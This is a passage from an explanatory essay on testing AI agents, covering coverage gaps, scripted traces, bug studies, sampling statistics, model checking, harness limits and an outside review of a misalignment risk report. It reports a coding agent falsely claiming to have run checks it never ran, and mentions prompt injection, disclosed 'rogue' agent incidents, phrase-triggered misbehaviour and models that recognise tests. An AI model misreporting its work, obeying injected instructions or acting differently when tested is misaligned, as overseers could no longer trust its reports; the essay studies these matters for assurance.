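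Hasan and colleagues illustrate the risk with an invented home assistant. When a user says it is too dark to read, the assistant turns on the lights. After the supplier updates the underlying model, the assistant instead asks whether the user wants the lamp on. The assistant's code hasn't changed, so its ordinary tests still pass. To catch the change, the developers would need a test that sends the prompt to the real model and checks whether the assistant calls the lighting tool.

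Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, looked for different kinds of tests in 157 open-source agent projects:

| Kind of test | Projects with at least one |
| --- | --- |
| Conventional tests | 87% |
| Security or safety tests | 61% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or similar | 50% |
| Prompt injection and other attacks on the model | 5% |

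In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or message that the agent will read. Only eight projects had tests for this or similar attacks. Dai and colleagues also found few tests of tool failures that unfold over several steps. Because they recorded only whether a project had each kind of test, a project with one security test counts the same as one with hundreds.

They also point to a problem similar to the dependence on history in BDI agents. In 78% of the projects, an action that the harness checks in one mode, such as when a user is present, might be reachable through another, such as an automatic mode. These cases need review but have not been confirmed as faults. Still, a test showing that the agent asks for permission in the interactive mode is weak evidence that it will do so in the automatic one.

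Agent projects also have few tests of how an agent handles failures. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agents in which only 7–8% of tests concerned security, performance, resilience and similar requirements, and most of those tested security. Far fewer tested resilience, which includes what the agent does when a tool times out or a service is unreachable. Testers have to cause such failures deliberately, and agent frameworks rarely give them a way to do it.

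The surveys probably understate how much developers test the model. Hasan and colleagues counted unit tests, which usually check one small piece of code, while a single evaluation can test a model over many steps. Companies may also keep their evaluations private. The low numbers are better evidence about the automatic checks that run whenever a developer changes the code.

### Recorded traces and simulated replies

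Engineers at BMW and Amazon have shown how to include more of the agent in those automatic checks. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, describe tests that examine the agent's internal steps as well as its final answer. A test works as follows:

1. The tester writes the user's messages and, where needed, the replies that a simulated model will return.
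2. The agent runs, and the harness records a trace of which tools it called, with what arguments, and what they returned.
3. The test compares the trace with what should have happened, and fails if they differ.

One of their agents is a prototype that helps drivers. In one test, the simulated model greets the driver and checks the vehicle, and the real model takes over when the driver asks for winter tyres. The test passes if the agent looks up the available appointments and books the right one, whatever words it uses, so testers can translate the driver's messages and run the same check in another language.

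The engineers also simulate tools. To test another agent, which diagnoses faults in cloud services, the tester gives it invented error logs instead of breaking a real service. The tester then checks that the agent consults the system's design before the logs and traces the problem to its source.

The published coverage of the driver-assistance agent is 96%, far above the average in Xiong and colleagues' study. But the agent is very small, with 136 statements in the measured files, and the percentage combines statements and branches. The tests ran 135 of the statements but took only 14 of the 20 branches, or 70%. Kohl and colleagues report that the method made faults quicker to trace, but acknowledge that they did not compare development with and without it.

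A fully scripted test gives no evidence that the model would send the scripted reply. If the developers change the prompt or switch models, the agent may behave differently while the test still passes. The tester may also leave out a reply that the real model often sends, or write one that it never would. HarnessTester had the second problem. Seven of the 50 bugs it appeared to find in the historical experiment were false alarms, typically because the test set up a situation that could not occur or expected behavior that the program did not guarantee.

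Mixing scripted and real replies, as in the winter-tyre test, covers some of this gap. A tester can script a rare history, such as two failed tool calls and a misleading error message, and see what the real model does next. But each test samples the model's behaviour only once, and small differences between the scripted text and what the model would have written can affect its next step.

### Failures in released agents

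In September 2026, OpenAI published six accounts of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models, which ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026) summarises. They were the first under a new disclosure framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). Four more followed in October, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI classed two of these as critical but, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), did not discover or disclose them until months later.

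These accounts show that serious failures get past a leading developer's tests, but not how common such failures are. OpenAI decides what to publish, and the number of incidents doesn't show how many runs went well. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) notes that the company was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues, so staff may report more incidents even if the agents behave no worse. The delay over the two critical cases suggests that others may still be undiscovered. Nobody appears to have published how many of the incidents followed an obstacle or a failed step.

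Many smaller failures probably never reach a public report. *Characterizing Agents in Production*, which draws on 20 case studies and a survey of 306 practitioners, found that 68% of agents in production take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. If that person notices a mistake, they can correct it without reporting it.

Bug reports allow a rough count. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, studied reports about two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and two frameworks, LangChain and CrewAI. They wanted bugs that appear only when the model sends a particular reply and the harness handles it badly. They found 255 among 3,037 reports:

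| What the user saw | Bugs |
| --- | --- |
| A wrong result with no warning | 108 |
| A crash | 71 |
| An error message instead of an answer | 34 |
| A loop of repeated attempts | 33 |
| An agent that stopped responding | 9 |

The loops are the clearest sign of failed recovery. In 19 of the 33 loops, the model had called a tool with arguments in an unexpected form, so the loop probably began with a failed call. Another eight occurred because the model did not follow an instruction, which can happen without a failed step. The 19 loops make up about 7% of the 255 bugs, so at least that share probably followed a failure. The true share could be much higher, because Chen and colleagues classified the bugs by symptom and model behaviour, not by whether an earlier step had failed.

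How a project handled failures also affected what users saw. When a model sent unexpected arguments, LangChain usually crashed (11 of 12 cases). Gemini CLI often returned the error to the model and let it try again, and 13 of its 29 cases became loops.

The sample favours bugs that people notice and discuss. Chen and colleagues kept only reports with enough comments or a linked code change, with thresholds that varied by project. Users can easily see a crash, but they may never discover that a confident-sounding answer is wrong. In one Codex case, the agent claimed to have run several checks with browser tools, but the user had never given it access to those tools and the harness had no record of the calls. Wrong results with no warning are the largest group in the sample, and are probably even more common among bugs that nobody reported.

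### Whether earlier tests could have found these bugs

In 168 of the 255 cases, the trigger was an event such as an empty reply, a missing argument, a call to a tool that does not exist or a command that runs too long. A test with a simulated model could have reproduced these bugs if someone had thought of the trigger. In the other 87, the model did not follow its instructions or produced a false statement. A tester can script those replies too, but only runs with the real model would show that it produces them. Developers accepted changes to the harness for 50 of the 168 bugs (30%) and 12 of the 87 (14%).

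Complete branch coverage would not have guaranteed that tests found even the bugs with scriptable triggers. Three examples show why:

- **Repeated edits.** Gemini CLI tried to replace a passage in a file, but the text it searched for did not exactly match. The edit failed, the agent read the file again, made the same mistake, and continued until it reached a limit or the user stopped it. One failed edit is enough to cover the branch, while the loop appears only if the failure repeats.
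- **A command that timed out.** Codex stopped a command that had taken too long, but a second process started by that command kept running. The harness waited indefinitely for its output to end. A test with a simple slow command would have covered the timeout branch and passed.
- **A shortened history.** When a conversation grew too long, Codex replaced it with a summary that left out the files it had already edited. The agent then made a new plan as if it had just started. Any long conversation would have run the summarising code, but a test would also have had to check what the summary contained.

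Each bug, like the go-home agent's ticket fault, depends on a condition that branch coverage does not require. Once a user has reported such a bug, reproducing the condition can take fairly little effort. Kohl and colleagues recommend taking the user's input from the failed run's trace, scripting the rest of the conversation where necessary, and writing a test that fails until the developers fix the bug.

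## What a sample of runs can show, and what other assurance adds

A tester who cannot cover all of an agent's paths can still estimate how often the agent goes wrong, usually by running it on a random sample of the tasks users are likely to give it and counting the faulty runs. Paths tend to appear in the sample in proportion to how often users would meet them, so rare ones hardly ever appear. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of runs, not the number of paths, so 300 runs measure the fault rate of an agent with trillions of paths as precisely as that of an agent with ten.

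### How often a BDI agent fails

Winikoff and Cranefield calculated both path counts and failure rates for their uniform trees. In a tree with three applicable plans per goal, three subgoals per plan, one action in each position and four layers of goals (j = k = 3, ℓ = 1, d = 4), an agent that meets no obstacles performs 79 actions. Without failure handling, all 79 must succeed. If each has a 1% chance of failing, the agent achieves its goal in 0.99⁷⁹ = 45% of runs and fails in 55%.

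With failure handling, a goal fails only if all three of its plans fail. Let g(d) be the probability that a goal with d layers fails, and p(d) the probability that a plan with d layers of goals below it fails:

```
p(0) = 0.01
g(d) = p(d−1)³
p(d) = 1 − (1 − ε) × (1 − g(d))³
```

Here ε is the chance that at least one of the plan's own actions fails. A plan above the bottom layer has four actions, so ε = 1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9%. Its subgoals hardly ever fail, so the plan fails about 4% of the time. The goal above it fails about 0.04³ of the time, or 0.006%.

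| Layers of goals | 1% action failures, no failure handling | 1%, failure handling | 5% action failures, no failure handling | 5%, failure handling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 7% | 0.006% | 30% | 0.64% |
| 3 | 22% | 0.006% | 72% | 0.81% |
| 4 | 55% | 0.006% | 98% | 0.86% |

The tree with three layers has about 2.6 × 10¹⁰⁷ failed paths, which together account for 0.0062% of its runs. A tester needs about 48,300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. (The chance of seeing none in n runs is 0.999938ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about that number.) A simulated agent running a thousand tests a second could finish them in under a minute. At $5 a run, the low end of Bhardwaj's estimate for a complex LLM agent, they would cost about $240,000.

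Recoveries are much easier to observe than failures to recover. In the four-layer tree, at least one action fails in 55% of runs, and the agent recovers in all but about one in 8,800 of those runs.

Winikoff and Cranefield assume for simplicity that actions fail independently, and the calculated failure rate of 0.006% depends on that assumption. Real failures often have a common cause. If a storm makes all three top-level plans fail in one run in 1,000, the true failure rate is at least 0.1%, or 16 times the calculated rate.

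The figure also leaves out goals that fail because no plan is applicable. If this happens 1% of the time, the failure rate with failure handling rises from 0.006% to 1.1%, and about 270 runs are enough to see a failed one. Even a 0.5% chance, half that of a failed action, raises the rate to 0.6%. The top goal may have no applicable plan at the outset, so the agent's failure rate can't be lower than the chance of this happening. Winikoff and Cranefield's own results therefore suggest that this possibility matters for agents with failure handling, contrary to their conclusion that it matters little if it is unlikely compared with a failed action.

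These rates also measure how often an agent fails, not how often it behaves incorrectly. Four of the eight paths that expose the go-home agent's ticket fault count as successes.

### What a sample without faults establishes

Suppose the tester judges n independent runs and finds no fault. If the true fault rate were p, a clean sample would occur with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The tester can therefore rule out rates above 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The upper limit on the fault rate is about 6% after 50 clean runs, 1% after 300, and 0.1% after 3,000. A single fault raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

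Even after 3,000 clean runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on an agent's fault rate is about 0.1%. At that rate, an agent that handles a million tasks a month would get about 1,000 of them wrong. This limit assumes that whoever judges the runs recognises every fault. If the judge notices only half of them, the limit doubles.

Bhardwaj includes this uncertainty in the test results by adding a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail. Suppose an agent must succeed in at least 90% of runs, and it succeeds in 46 out of 50. That is 92%, but the 95% confidence interval (by the Wilson method, which Bhardwaj uses) is 81% to 97%, so the verdict is inconclusive. At the same observed rate, 500 runs would still be too few, with an interval of 89.3% to 94.1%. With 1,000 runs, the lower end rises to 90.2% and the agent passes.

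A tester can use fewer runs by checking the evidence after each one and stopping once it is strong enough. The statistician Abraham Wald developed this method in the 1940s, and it reduced the number of runs by 78% in Bhardwaj's experiments. It saves the most runs when an agent is clearly good or clearly bad. It helps much less with rare faults, because each clean run adds little evidence. Ruling out a fault rate of 0.1% still takes roughly 3,000 clean runs.

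An average success rate can also make an agent seem more reliable than it is for someone who uses it every day. An agent that succeeds on a task 90% of the time has only a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row. Some benchmarks therefore give credit for a task only if the agent succeeds on every repeat. The size of the drop in score helps show whether failures are spread across tasks or concentrated in a few. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and never on the tenth also averages 90%, but its score stays at 90% under the stricter rule. Its developers know which task to fix, and retrying that task wouldn't help users.

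### Failure rates too low to test

Some systems need failure rates far lower than a sample can establish. A common requirement for flight-control software is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce that to 34 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued on such grounds that testing cannot measure failure rates this low.

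They also considered getting round the problem by having separate teams write several versions of a program, so that one can make up for another's failures. If three versions each failed once in 1,000 runs, independently, all three would fail together once in a billion. But experiments had found that separately written versions tend to fail on the same inputs, and measuring how often they fail together takes as many tests as measuring the whole system. The same objection applies to the 0.006% failure rate for BDI agents, because it comes from multiplying the failure rates of three plans.

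Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They reasoned that, without other evidence, a system that has run for some number of hours without failing has roughly an even chance of running that long again without failing. Other evidence, such as careful development or experience with similar systems, can strengthen the case, but they did not think it could close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

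The same limit affects LLM agents at less extreme rates. Ruling out a fault rate above one in a million takes three million clean runs. These would cost $90,000 at about three cents each, the average in Bhardwaj's experiments with short tasks, or $15 million at $5 each, before paying anyone to judge them.

### How likely the next run is to be new

The Chao1 formula estimates how many paths exist in total. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, concerns a more modest quantity, the probability that the next run takes a path that the tester hasn't yet seen. It equals the number of paths seen exactly once divided by the number of runs. For the earlier sample of 50 runs, in which 22 paths appeared once, it is:

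```
f₁ / n = 22 / 50 = 44%
```

To see why this works, imagine setting aside one of the 50 runs and checking whether its path appears among the other 49. For 22 of the runs, it does not. Each of those would have taken a path not seen before if it had come last.

The Good–Turing estimate is accurate for the agent with 10,028 paths, for which Chao1 would estimate only 78. The average chance that run 51 takes an unseen path is 43.6%, almost exactly the Good–Turing figure. Fifty runs are still a small sample, though, and a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 25% to 63%.

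Whether a path has been seen before does not show whether it is correct. If the tester has judged all 50 runs and found them correct, the rule of three already gives an upper bound of about 6% on the fault rate. The Good–Turing estimate does not require anyone to judge the runs, so a team can calculate it from thousands of logs. A high estimate means that more runs will probably reveal new behaviour.

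Software testers already use the estimate in fuzzing, in which one program runs another on many generated inputs and checks for crashes. Marcel Böhme's *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (2018) treats each newly reached part of the program as a new species. If a new kind of crash also counts as a new species, the chance that the next input discovers any new species is an upper limit on the chance that it causes a new kind of crash.

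Böhme, Danushka Liyanage and Valentin Wüstholz found in 2021 that ordinary estimates understate the remaining risk when a fuzzer bases new inputs on earlier ones. Many fuzzers keep inputs that reached new code and make variations of them, so the chance of finding a particular fault rises as the fuzzing continues. An engineer who trusted the estimates might stop orders of magnitude too early. A team that chooses each new agent test based on earlier results should expect the same bias.

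### Forecasting behaviour too rare to sample

Good–Turing estimates the total probability of unseen behaviour, but not the probability of any particular kind. Several recent methods try to estimate how often a language model will do a specified thing that the tester may never have observed. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists work on two sources of rarity. Some of this work covers unusual inputs, and the rest covers chance as the model generates its reply.

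*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) combines the two. Each query has an elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds with the behaviour in question. For some outputs, a tester can calculate this from the probabilities the model gives to each word, without waiting for the output to appear. The highest elicitation probability in a sample tends to grow predictably with the number of queries. Suppose it is one in a million among 100 queries and one in 100,000 among 1,000 queries. If the trend continued, a million queries would include one with a 1% chance of producing the behaviour. The paper's forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many queries as the tester had tried.

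Such a forecast works only if the most dangerous queries are extreme cases of a pattern visible in the sample. It would fail for a model that misbehaves only when it reads one specific phrase, because ordinary queries would show no trend towards misbehaving. The method is also harder to apply to an agent, because the probability of a 50-step run depends on what the tools return as well as on the model.

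Examples of a behaviour are more useful to developers than its rate. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for generating realistic transcripts of the kind in which the model would show the behaviour, without also generating thousands of ordinary ones. No training method from earlier work beat a simple baseline, which samples from the original model, keeps the transcripts that show the behaviour, and trains a copy of the model on them. The baseline becomes impractical when a behaviour is so rare that finding the first examples takes too many samples, and testers are also least likely to find these behaviours any other way.

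### When real use differs from the sample

All of these estimates describe the tasks that the tester sampled, and the mix of tasks may change after release. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 0.1% of routine requests and 5% of ambiguous ones. If 5% of the test requests are ambiguous, its overall error rate in testing is about 0.35%. If 30% of requests after release are ambiguous, the same agent's error rate is 1.57%, more than four times as high.

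Testers can partly correct for this by recording results separately for each kind of request and recalculating the average when the mix changes, but this doesn't work for requests that the sample left out. If those make up 2% of real use, the true fault rate could be up to two percentage points above the tester's limit, and more runs on the old tasks would not reduce that. Attackers make the problem worse because they look for inputs that cause faults and then use them repeatedly.

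Developers try to make their samples more realistic. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* describes one such method, Deployment Simulation, which estimates how often a model misbehaves in conversations like those it has after release. But greater realism doesn't make a sample larger, and the method's developers acknowledge that direct evaluation has too little statistical resolution for sufficiently rare behaviour.

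The agent can change too. Bhardwaj describes a support agent that sends 93% of customers' requests to the right department on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, because the supplier has silently updated the model. Recorded runs from real use can reveal a drop like this, but only after the agent has acted. Four of the six kinds of test in Bhardwaj's framework can reuse these recordings, which saves the cost of new runs.

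### Simpler agents and better-chosen tests

Winikoff and Cranefield considered alternatives for developers who can't test a whole BDI system. One is to keep goal-plan trees shallow and sparse, which sacrifices some of the flexibility that makes BDI agents attractive. The equations show that this can be a poor trade. Reducing the 91-goal tree from three plans per goal to two would cut its paths from about 3.6 × 10¹⁰⁷ to 4.6 × 10²⁶, still far too many to cover. If each action has a 1% chance of failing, the agent would also fail about 30 times as often, in 0.19% of runs instead of 0.006%.

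Removing failure handling makes the 91-goal tree small enough to cover, but the agent then fails in 22% of its runs. Winikoff and Cranefield reject this because it removes the ability to recover, which is one of the main reasons to use a BDI agent.

They are more interested in choosing tests better. A detailed model of the environment could show which failures are plausible, and the behaviour space may have patterns that testers could exploit. They also mention evolutionary testing, which repeatedly varies and combines the most challenging tests to find harder ones. They aren't very optimistic about these approaches because there are so many paths. A suite chosen for difficulty is also no longer a random sample of use. If 20 of its 100 tests reveal a fault, the tester has 20 useful bug reports but no estimate of how often users will encounter a fault. A team that also wants that estimate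 needs a second set of tests, sampled at random from use.

Testing each goal separately would need far fewer tests, but it is difficult to reproduce every history that might lead up to a subgoal.

### Model checking of BDI programs

Model checking examines every such history without running each one. The model checker, a program, explores all the states that a system can reach and looks for one that violates a written requirement. When different paths lead to the same state, it examines what follows only once. For example, the train plan in the go-home tree can fail in seven ways, but if the agent remembers only that the plan failed, the checker has to examine the bus plan just once afterwards. If the model includes the agent's ticket records, the checker examines the histories with an open train ticket separately and will find the fault in the bus ride.

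Checking states instead of paths can greatly reduce the work. In Winikoff's control-flow graph, the 24 trillion paths of the 21-goal tree run through 364 nodes for attempted actions. But a state also includes the agent's beliefs and surroundings. The Daimler model had about 100 variables. Even if each had only two values, there would be about 10³⁰ combinations. Many of these could never occur, but a checker has to work out which ones can.

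In 2014 Winikoff and Cranefield judged model checking promising but still limited to quite small systems. Some of the work they reviewed did not use plans and goals at all, and one of the main studies of a BDI language left out failure handling. In 2022 Blair Archibald, Muffy Calder, Michele Sevegnani and Mengwei Xu filled that gap with a method that covers failure recovery and concurrent tasks, and tried it on a small example with drones. In 2023 they added actions with uncertain outcomes, so that a checker can calculate the probability that an agent completes its mission. Other researchers have verified the decision-making of agents that control vehicles in a convoy, using a separate tool to check the timing.

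These case studies are closer in size to the go-home agent than to a large industrial system, but they do show that failure handling is no longer an obstacle in principle. A checker's proof still depends on people having described the environment and the requirements correctly. If nobody had written down that a broken ticket machine leaves an unfinished record, the checker would report that the go-home agent is correct.

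### Limits enforced by the harness

Bhardwaj considers probabilistic model checking infeasible for LLM agents because it needs an explicit model of their states. Developers can avoid this problem by verifying that a property of the harness holds whatever the LLM does. For this check, they replace the LLM with a component that may request any tool call at any time.

If an agent can make payments, and its harness refuses any payment above $100 and any payment after the twentieth in a day, the agent can't spend more than $2,000 a day. This limit holds whichever execution path the model takes, because every payment goes through the same few lines of code. Those lines need to store only a date and a counter, so a tester or a model checker can examine them completely.

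The guarantee fails if there is another route to the payment service, such as a command line. Most of the agent projects that Dai and colleagues examined might have such unchecked routes. A limit also allows bad payments below the threshold as well as good ones. The agent that took a payment link from the wrong email could still have paid a fraudster $100. Tighter limits reduce the possible damage, but they also block legitimate work or require a person to approve more of it.

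Winikoff and Cranefield end with a similar recommendation for BDI agents. They compare an agent to a pilot or surgeon, whom an examiner can certify without being sure how they will behave in every situation. Where mistakes would be serious, the surrounding system needs its own precautions, such as a co-pilot or a second check of the information. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of runs and a reviewer misses 10% of mistakes, a mistake gets through in 0.1% of runs. This figure holds only if the agent's worst mistakes are no harder to spot than the others. A reviewer built on the same language model may well overlook the mistakes the agent is prone to make.

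### An outside review of an AI developer's assurance

Developers of the most capable models have to combine these kinds of evidence to argue that a system is safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes this kind of argument about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It claims, among other things, that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, that the expected harm from misalignment confined to particular situations is low, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. These safeguards include monitoring the models' activity within the company and restricting what they can reach.

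Anthropic gives four arguments for its claim that hidden, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". They concern earlier models, adversarial training experiments, the training of the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Anthropic rates the conclusion each argument supports on its own as no stronger than "unlikely". Combining them into "very unlikely" is reasonable only if they would not all be wrong for the same reason. A model that recognises when it is being tested could undermine both the current tests and the experience with earlier models. Anthropic lists this among its report's limitations, along with the possibility that some misalignment appears only in situations that are harder to find than it expects. Running more of the same tests would not remove either problem.

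In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, published an assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

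Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their review is therefore better evidence about the quality of Anthropic's argument than about the models. Anthropic could veto the review's publication or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during the publication process. The favourable conclusion depends mainly on what the models could not yet do, so a more capable model would need a new assessment even if it passed all the same tests.
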